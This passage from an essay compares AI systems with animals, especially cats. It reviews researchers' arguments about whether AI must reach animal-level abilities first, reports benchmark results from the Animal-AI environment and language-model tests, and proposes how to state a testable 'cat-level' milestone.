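4. Therefore, human-level AI has to wait until someone builds them.

The argument would work just as well without cats in its first premise. But cats are still evidence that an animal can have these abilities without language and with a fairly small brain, which gives researchers some reason to look for those abilities in places other than text.

Whether premise 3 is true depends on what "human-level" means. LeCun and Manyika record that LeCun uses it for systems with all the capabilities of humans, which makes the premise true by definition. Many people mean something narrower, such as a system that could do most scientific or office work. Such a system might never need to climb stairs, since people who can't climb stairs do that work too.

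The premise therefore has to be defended separately for each ability. It is strongest for lasting memory and continual learning, because almost any long job requires a worker to remember what happened last week and improve with practice. Even people who expect language models to succeed tend to agree. It is weakest for physical skill, which is very important for a robot caring for an elderly parent but hardly matters for help with a proof.

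The modest argument also doesn't establish when AI must gain the missing abilities. Engineers might add them last, to systems that already surpass people at most other things. So the argument is a reason to expect a delay before AI can do everything a person can, but not a similar delay before it can do many things better than people.

### Ghosts, planes and birds

Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, questions whether AI has to pass through an animal stage. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), a response to Sutton's interview, he compares language models to ghosts, "imperfect replicas" that engineers distil from human documents. He thinks they could become more like animals over time, or become less like them and still change the world. In the second case, ghosts would be to animals as planes are to birds.

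Aircraft could cross oceans without first matching a sparrow's abilities, and they still can't land on a twig. The analogy to AI works well if people want AI for particular jobs. It doesn't help someone who defines human-level AI as having every human ability, because planes still can't do everything birds can.

Karpathy also doubts that animals learn as much from scratch as Sutton suggests. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It could hardly do so if it had to learn to run by moving its muscles at random, so evolution must have given its brain a good starting point. Training on internet text, which he calls "our crappy evolution", gives AI systems a different starting point. Zebras are an extreme case, since human babies take about a year to walk, but the example shows that copying an animal's learning might also require copying what it is born with.

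Karpathy's *The space of minds* (November 2025) describes animal intelligence as a single point, or a little cloud, in a large space of possible minds. He expects animals to have more even abilities than language models, because an animal can die if it fails at any task. That exaggerates how many tasks affect survival. A carrion crow that loses track of food under moving cups will not starve, because it rarely needs to track food this way in the wild. But his picture shows why one label can't describe both animals and language models well. A system that starts somewhere else in the space may acquire a cat's abilities in any order, or only some of them.

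In an interview quoted by Simon Willison, Karpathy says researchers should make AI systems more animal-like. So he agrees with Sutton that animals have useful abilities that AI lacks, but he doesn't think researchers have to start by building an animal.

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel defends a similar position, arguing that imitation and learning from experience work together. AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly from human games, played better than any person, and AlphaZero, which learned without human games, played better still. To Patel, this suggests that starting from human data needn't stop a system from becoming superhuman, even if a method that doesn't use human data eventually overtakes it. He adds that AI systems trained by trial and error have won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but could not have done so without first learning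 from human text.

Sutton had already answered part of this in the interview. He accepts that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and then move to learning from experience, but says that in practice they become attached to the human knowledge and lose out to people whose methods scale better. Even if this claim about researchers' behavior is right, it suggests that language models are a poor long-term approach, not that a machine must resemble a squirrel before it can do mathematics.

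Patel concedes that Sutton has identified real gaps in language models, including their lack of continual learning and their need for enormous amounts of data. But he points out that AI development has reversed the order seen in nature. Animals evolved to learn from rewards before some of them learned to imitate, whereas engineers first built systems that imitate and are now training them to pursue goals. The Olympiad results are a particular problem for Moravec's plan, because abstract reasoning was supposed to appear only in his fourth generation, after robots had learned like mice and rehearsed like monkeys. Moravec explained computers' early strength in arithmetic by noting that animals had evolved perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years but had never needed to be good at calculation.

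The computer scientist Stuart Russell shares LeCun's interest in how machines represent the world but doesn't accept his account of it. Russell told Brodsky that AI had used world models, which predict how a situation will change, since the 1950s. He also said that humanity had taken tens of thousands of years to get from images on the retina to the equations of electromagnetism. Cats receive such images too, so a machine that understood a room as well as a cat does might still be a long way from doing physics. If Russell is right, cat-level AI would be further from human level than Sutton's remark about squirrels suggests.

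Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, disagrees with him most sharply. Hinton holds that language models understand language and don't merely regurgitate it, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*. LeCun told his audience at Brown that these systems "fool us into thinking they are smart" because they handle language well. *Two Paths to Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023) treats digital and biological intelligence as different kinds, which fits Karpathy's picture better than it fits a ladder.

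Hinton and LeCun could both be partly right, since a system might understand much of what people write and still be helpless in a cluttered kitchen. But if Hinton is right about language, machines have learned to understand it without first understanding the physical world as well as a cat does. Cat-level intelligence would then not have to come before understanding language, an ability people have long placed near the top of the ladder.

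## How do AI systems compare with animals, ability by ability?

People who argue about whether AI has reached the level of a cat or a squirrel rarely cite test results. Researchers could give machines the tests that psychologists give animals, but a computer program has no paws, eyes or appetite. One solution is to rebuild the experiments inside a computer game and let the program play.

### Animal experiments as a game

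*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) introduced such a game. The player is a ball in a fenced arena 40 times as wide as itself. It sees only what is in front of it and can turn and move forwards or backwards. Green and yellow balls stand for food, and touching a red one usually ends the game. The player loses points as time passes, which gives it a reason to hurry, as hunger does for a laboratory animal.

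Ramps, tunnels, transparent walls and movable blocks let researchers copy many experiments. A later paper also called *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a task with two blocks, one of which knocks the food into a deadly zone if the player pushes it. In another task, the lights go out while the food rolls behind a wall, and the player has to work out where it went.

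The full set has 300 tasks, each in three versions, sorted into ten levels. The last column of the table shows whether any of 30 programs from a 2019 competition passed the level on average, based on four tasks per level.

| Level | What the player has to do | Related animal experiments | Did any program pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to food in an open arena | None, since any animal must be able to feed itself | Yes |
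| 2 | Choose the better of several visible rewards | Y-shaped mazes | Yes |
| 3 | Get round or over obstacles | Detours, the cylinder task | No |
| 4 | Reach food without touching danger zones | Variants of Y-shaped mazes | Yes |
| 5 | Infer where food is from where it isn't | Radial mazes | Yes |
| 6 | Repeat earlier kinds of task in new colours | Control tests | No |
| 7 | Keep going when the view goes dark | Radial mazes in the dark | Yes |
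| 8 | Find food that has moved out of sight | Primate Cognition Test Battery | No |
| 9 | Choose the larger number of rewards | Number tests | No |
| 10 | Use blocks as tools | Trap tubes, string pulling | No |

### Programs against children

More than 60 programs entered that competition, the Animal-AI Olympics. Their developers could study the arena and its objects, but not the tasks. Most programs used reinforcement learning. The winner, Trrrrr, sought out ramps because its developers had rewarded it for moving upwards during training.

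In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) gave 40 of the tasks to children aged six to ten. The 52 children in the analysis earned an average of 61 percent of the available points. The 30 programs averaged 34 percent, and the best of them earned 49 percent. The children and the programs did about equally well on the first two levels, but the children did better on the other eight.

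The children had twice as long for each task, partly to allow for slower reactions. But the researchers excluded any player that failed too many of the easiest tasks, which removed seven of 59 children and 24 of 54 programs. Without that rule, the gap would probably have been wider.

The programs' mistakes suggest they had learned less than their successes implied. They could usually reach food in a plain arena, but did much worse at a similar task when the walls, floor and ceiling were an unfamiliar colour. A player that understood the task would have ignored the colours, as the children did.

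No animals played the game. Animals have passed many of the original experiments, but steering a ball on a screen could be harder or easier for them than walking round a real wall. Voudouris and colleagues hope that animals will eventually play using a joystick or touchscreen. Until then, the game compares machines with people on tests modelled on animal research, so its results provide only indirect evidence about animals.

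Two later programs, Dreamer-v3 and PPO, each named after its learning method, did worse than the 2019 winners even though they had practised on the test tasks. Voudouris and colleagues trained them on one version of each of the 300 tasks, then tested them on all three versions. Dreamer-v3 would have come 25th of 64 in the competition, just ahead of a program that followed simple hand-written rules. PPO would have come 61st, one place below a program that moved at random.

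PPO can still work well, since Trrrrr and the runner-up, ironbar, both used customised forms of it. The developers designed their own training for these programs, which seems to have mattered more than practice on the tasks. Both programs passed more of the level 1 tasks than the children did, although the children tried only four of them.

Training also affected performance in a simulated version of the classic experiment in which a rat presses a lever for food. Dreamer-v3 learned to press a button and collect the reward. It did better when it started training right in front of the button and was moved further away in stages, which is also how people often train animals.

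### Language models in the arena

*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested three leading language models of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on the same 40 tasks. Each model received a picture of the arena, wrote a command to turn or move a certain distance, and then received the next picture. It had three tries at each task.

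The children did better than the models on every level. The models solved some tasks on the first two levels, but very few on the later ones. In a second experiment on the first three levels, showing a worked example beforehand made no clear difference overall.

The controls may have caused some of these failures. The models saw nothing while a command was running, so one that turned all the way round could miss food beside it. They often aimed almost straight at the food and then went just past it. They could send only 30 commands per task, while the children could act continuously until time ran out. Mecattaf and colleagues accept that steering may have been harder than the reasoning the tasks were meant to test.

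This is Bitterman's problem of contextual variables again. Researchers who redesign a puzzle to suit a marmoset's eyes should also adapt the controls to suit a language model. Mecattaf and colleagues suggest first training the models to steer, much as an experimenter lets a pigeon get used to a maze. These models are now two years old, so we can't tell from their scores how current models would do.

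### Robots and cats

An AI agent that moves as a ball in a simulation doesn't need balance or grip. A cat uses the same body to jump onto a shelf, squeeze through a gap, catch a moving animal and find its way around a strange house. Some four-legged robots climb stairs and cross rough ground, and many robot vacuum cleaners map a home and return to their chargers. A single machine that combines such skills in an unfamiliar place is much harder to find.

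Brooks's example of a robot that still can't carry a parcel from a van into a house shows how hard ordinary buildings are for robots, but it doesn't compare robots with cats, because cats don't do that task either. Comparisons of the two usually rely on everyday observation rather than on a test given to both. This hardly matters for catching mice, where cats are obviously better. It matters more for remembering a route or finding a hidden object, because a robot with a good map might do well.

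### Two profiles of language models

There is much more evidence about how well AI systems answer questions. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a theory of human intelligence that psychologists developed by factor analysis of people's test scores, and made each ability worth ten points.

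| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 dominates GPT-4, since it did at least as well on every ability and better on seven. Its total score was more than double GPT-4's, but it did no better at storing long-term memories, which here means continuing to learn new information from recent experience. A cat that learns where its owner has moved the food bowl has some of this ability. Both models have since been replaced, so the scores show how AI progressed rather than where it stands now.

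The scheme is not useful for assessing a cat. Thirty of the 100 points are for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out movement and touch, because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its body. This omission is reasonable for comparing AI with educated adults, but it excludes much of what a cat does well.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, tested six systems from Google and OpenAI, including some small, cheap ones, on 19,535 questions from 22 existing sets of tests. Like Zhou and colleagues, they had language models rate what each question demanded. They then estimated how much demand each system could handle on eight abilities, based on its pattern of right and wrong answers. The table gives the averages for the six systems.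 The scale is logarithmic, so each extra point multiplies the estimated capability by about 2.7.

| Ability | Estimated capability | Correct answers on questions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (knowledge of facts) | 5.6 | 59% |
| Social cognition | 4.1 | 65% |
| Language | 4.0 | 59% |
| Combining and controlling information | 3.7 | 59% |
| Episodic memory (memory for events) | 3.2 | 56% |
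| Planning and simulating actions | 2.0 | 57% |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.2 | 57% |
| Object permanence | 0.3 | 46% |

The percentages vary much less than the ability estimates because most questions require several abilities at once. A system may have learned every fact a question requires and still get it wrong because it loses track of an object. The statistical model is meant to identify which ability caused the error, but the estimates for the three weakest abilities are the hardest to separate from the others.

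The 5.6 for facts and the 0.3 for object permanence may also not be on the same scale. Prunty and colleagues don't assume that a given level is equally demanding across abilities. They set the levels partly by guessing what share of people could meet them, so the systems' weaknesses are weaknesses by human standards. A question about an object in a story is also a different test from watching food disappear behind a wall, and an animal that can't take the first might pass the second.

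Some of these weaknesses may not last. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 for planning, while the next-best system scored 2.37 and the other four averaged about 1.3.

### Easy pictures and hard proofs

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, but their chance of getting all four variants in a family right, with four tries at each, averaged 86 percent.

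Those 16 tries also show that mistakes cluster on particular questions. If a model got 97 percent of answers right and its mistakes fell at random, it would get all 16 right only 61 percent of the time (0.97¹⁶ = 0.61), but the actual figure was much higher. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers across the models, and extra time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

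Kelly and colleagues contrast these errors with AI's recent work in mathematics. Their examples include formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to prime numbers, in the proof-checking language Lean. On a ladder with counting near the bottom and mathematical research near the top, any system that could help with such work should count mugs easily.

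The contrast is real but smaller than it first appears. The people who tried the basic question from each family got 91 percent right, so on a single try the best models probably did at least as well as a typical person. Nobody gave people 16 tries at a family, so we can't tell whether 86 percent is low by human standards. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, and 58 percent of the final questions came with pictures, so we should expect errors to be somewhat concentrated in vision.

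Other tests also suggest that vision is a weakness. *Humanity's Sixth Sense (2026)* analysed 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual tasks. It attributed 53 percent of them to perception, 41 percent to inferring something the picture didn't show directly, and only 5 percent to abstract reasoning. In *HumanSightBench (2026)*, eight models all failed the same 62 percent of the counting questions on each of three tries.

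*HumanVQA (2026)* is evidence against a blind spot that all models share. Of the 518 questions about pictures that at least 85 percent of people answered correctly, only two were missed by nine or more of eleven strong models. All eleven models correctly answered 18 other questions that at least half of the people got wrong. Models may therefore see well in general but have trouble with certain tasks, such as counting. Tests built from models' past failures will contain more of those tasks.

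*Cognitive Dark Matter*, by Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), proposes that such uneven profiles arise because AI improves fastest where training data and tests are plentiful, and more slowly where people leave few records of what they are doing. People have written a great deal of mathematics, but hardly anyone describes how they keep track of a cup. If this is right, there is no reason to expect AI to acquire abilities in the order in which animals evolved them. A table in the paper lists visual perception among the abilities AI has mastered, and touch and lifelong learning among those that researchers have rarely explored. The tests with pictures suggest that "visual perception" is too broad a label, because recognising a mug and counting the mugs without steam are different skills.

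### Ranking models against one another

AI models are easy to rank against one another despite their uneven profiles. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities (2026)* analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used tests. One factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance, equivalent to an average correlation between tests of about 0.75. For animals, Poirier and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.185.

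*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI (2026)* reports an even larger share, 90 percent, for 19 models on five tests. That implies an average correlation of about 0.88, by the formula for the first component. But the sample was small, and when the analysis included a sixth test, one pair of tests had a correlation of just 0.04. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations (2026)* describes two earlier studies that found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73. Both studies also found more than one factor.

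These correlations are compatible with the uneven profiles. Suppose one model scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in counting, while another scores 70 and 20. Both are much better at mathematics than at counting, but the first model scores higher in each. The systems that Prunty and colleagues tested also had profiles of nearly the same shape, even though some systems were stronger overall.

The correlations probably arise because newer and larger models have usually had more training, which improves many abilities at once. In one of the earlier studies of language models, the largest factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's size. Similarly, in a sample of children aged three to fifteen, those with bigger vocabularies would also tend to be taller and run faster, because they were older. Many popular tests also overlap, so a model that does well on one is more likely to do well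 on another.

The ranking is less clear among close rivals. *HumanSightBench* compares models on 21 visual abilities. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the outright best on 11, but Qwen 3.8 Max beat it at perceiving colour. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.76 between models' general and scientific creativity, but the models ranked in a different order on each. Similarly, an overall score for primates separates apes from lemurs better than it separates capuchins from macaques.

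A scale for models summarises only the ways in which the tested models differ, so it can't be extended to animals, just as a scale for monkeys can't be extended to crows. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, so a scale based on the differences between them would give that ability no weight. A cat would get no credit for remembering where its food was yesterday, and it would score zero on the written tests that separate the models.

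Beyret and colleagues noted in 2019 that a machine can have one ability without the others that accompany it in animals. An animal that finds food behind a wall has to see, move and remember. Engineers can build a program that does only one of these, so we can infer little about a program's other abilities from its success at one.

### GPT-6 Astra and a cat

By the dominance test, a house cat doesn't dominate GPT-6 Astra, because Astra can solve written mathematics problems and a cat can't. Whether Astra dominates the cat depends on what body Astra has and which tests count.

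| Version of the machine | Likely result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Astra answering questions | Astra dominates the cat | A cat can't take the tests |
| Astra steering a simulated body | Unknown | Older models did badly, and no cat has played |
| Astra directing a robot in a real house | Neither dominates the other | Everyday observation, with no shared test |

The first result comes entirely from the choice of tests. Choosing only tests of jumping and hunting would be just as easy, and Astra would fail them because it has no body. A defender of Astra can fairly reply that failing for this reason doesn't show a lack of intelligence.

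Testing AI systems in simulated bodies makes the comparison with animals fairer. Animal-AI, for example, includes a version of the boxes from which Thorndike's cats learned to escape. But escaping a simulated box doesn't show that a model could work a real latch, and a simulated test could underrate a cat that can open one but doesn't understand a screen.

The robot is the fairest comparison for most purposes because it operates in the same house as the cat. A robot that used Astra could follow spoken instructions far better than a cat. The cat would almost certainly be better at jumping onto furniture and catching a mouse. It is harder to predict which would remember the house better after a month, because the robot could save notes and maps, and someone would have to decide whether consulting them counts as remembering.

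If a list of abilities includes both following instructions and catching mice, neither the robot nor the cat ranks above the other on it. Placing Astra above or below the cat in overall intelligence would therefore be misleading, even though one or the other is far ahead at almost any particular task.

### What a usable milestone would state

"Cat-level" could still be a useful milestone if whoever sets it says in advance what a machine must do to reach it. The example below is for a robot meant to match cats at finding hidden food.

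| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Find food hidden in one of three boxes, get round a transparent barrier to reach it, and return the next day to the box that held it |
| Body | A cat-sized wheeled robot with a camera, in a room where every box smells of food |
| Training allowed | Any videos or simulations, and one day in a different room, but no practice on the test tasks |
| Pass mark | On each task, a success rate no more than five percentage points below the average of 40 cats |

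The robot has to pass every task, because an average could hide a complete failure at one of them, as GPT-5's total hid its zero for long-term memory storage. Testers should also keep the exact tasks secret. Developers can now download the Animal-AI tasks, so a good score on them might come from practice. Changing the colour of the walls or the position of the boxes would help show whether the robot had learned the task or only what the room looked like.

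The description of the machine's body should cover what it can sense and how it acts. For example, the language models that steered with 30 commands faced a different task from the children who used arrow keys. Scenting every box stops the cats from finding the food by smell, which the robot can't do. If the milestone is meant to cover smell, the robot needs a chemical sensor instead of scented boxes.

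Nobody can give a robot and a cat equal training. The cat has had a life of experience and a brain shaped by evolution, while the robot may have watched a million hours of video. Whoever sets a milestone can still specify what the robot is allowed to learn from. If the milestone is only about performance, engineers might be allowed to program every skill by hand. But to show that the robot learns like a cat, it should start without the skill being tested and get about as much practice as the cats do.

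The pass mark should be based on how real cats perform. In Animal-AI, the children's average score was below the average pass mark, although at least six children solved every task. Most cats could likewise fail a mark that designers chose by intuition. The designers also have to decide whether occasional success is enough. The best models in *Humanity's First Exam* looked nearly perfect on single tries, but much less so when they had to be right every time.

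The test also needs enough trials to show that the robot performs close to the cats' level. Suppose that cats find the food 80 percent of the time, so the trials have to show that the robot's rate is above 75 percent. If its true rate is 85 percent, it would need a little over 100 trials to have an 80 percent chance of passing, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false pass. It would need more in practice, because the researchers would have only an estimate of the cats' rate. For the task of returning the next day, that many trials would take more than three months unless the team could run several identical robots at once.
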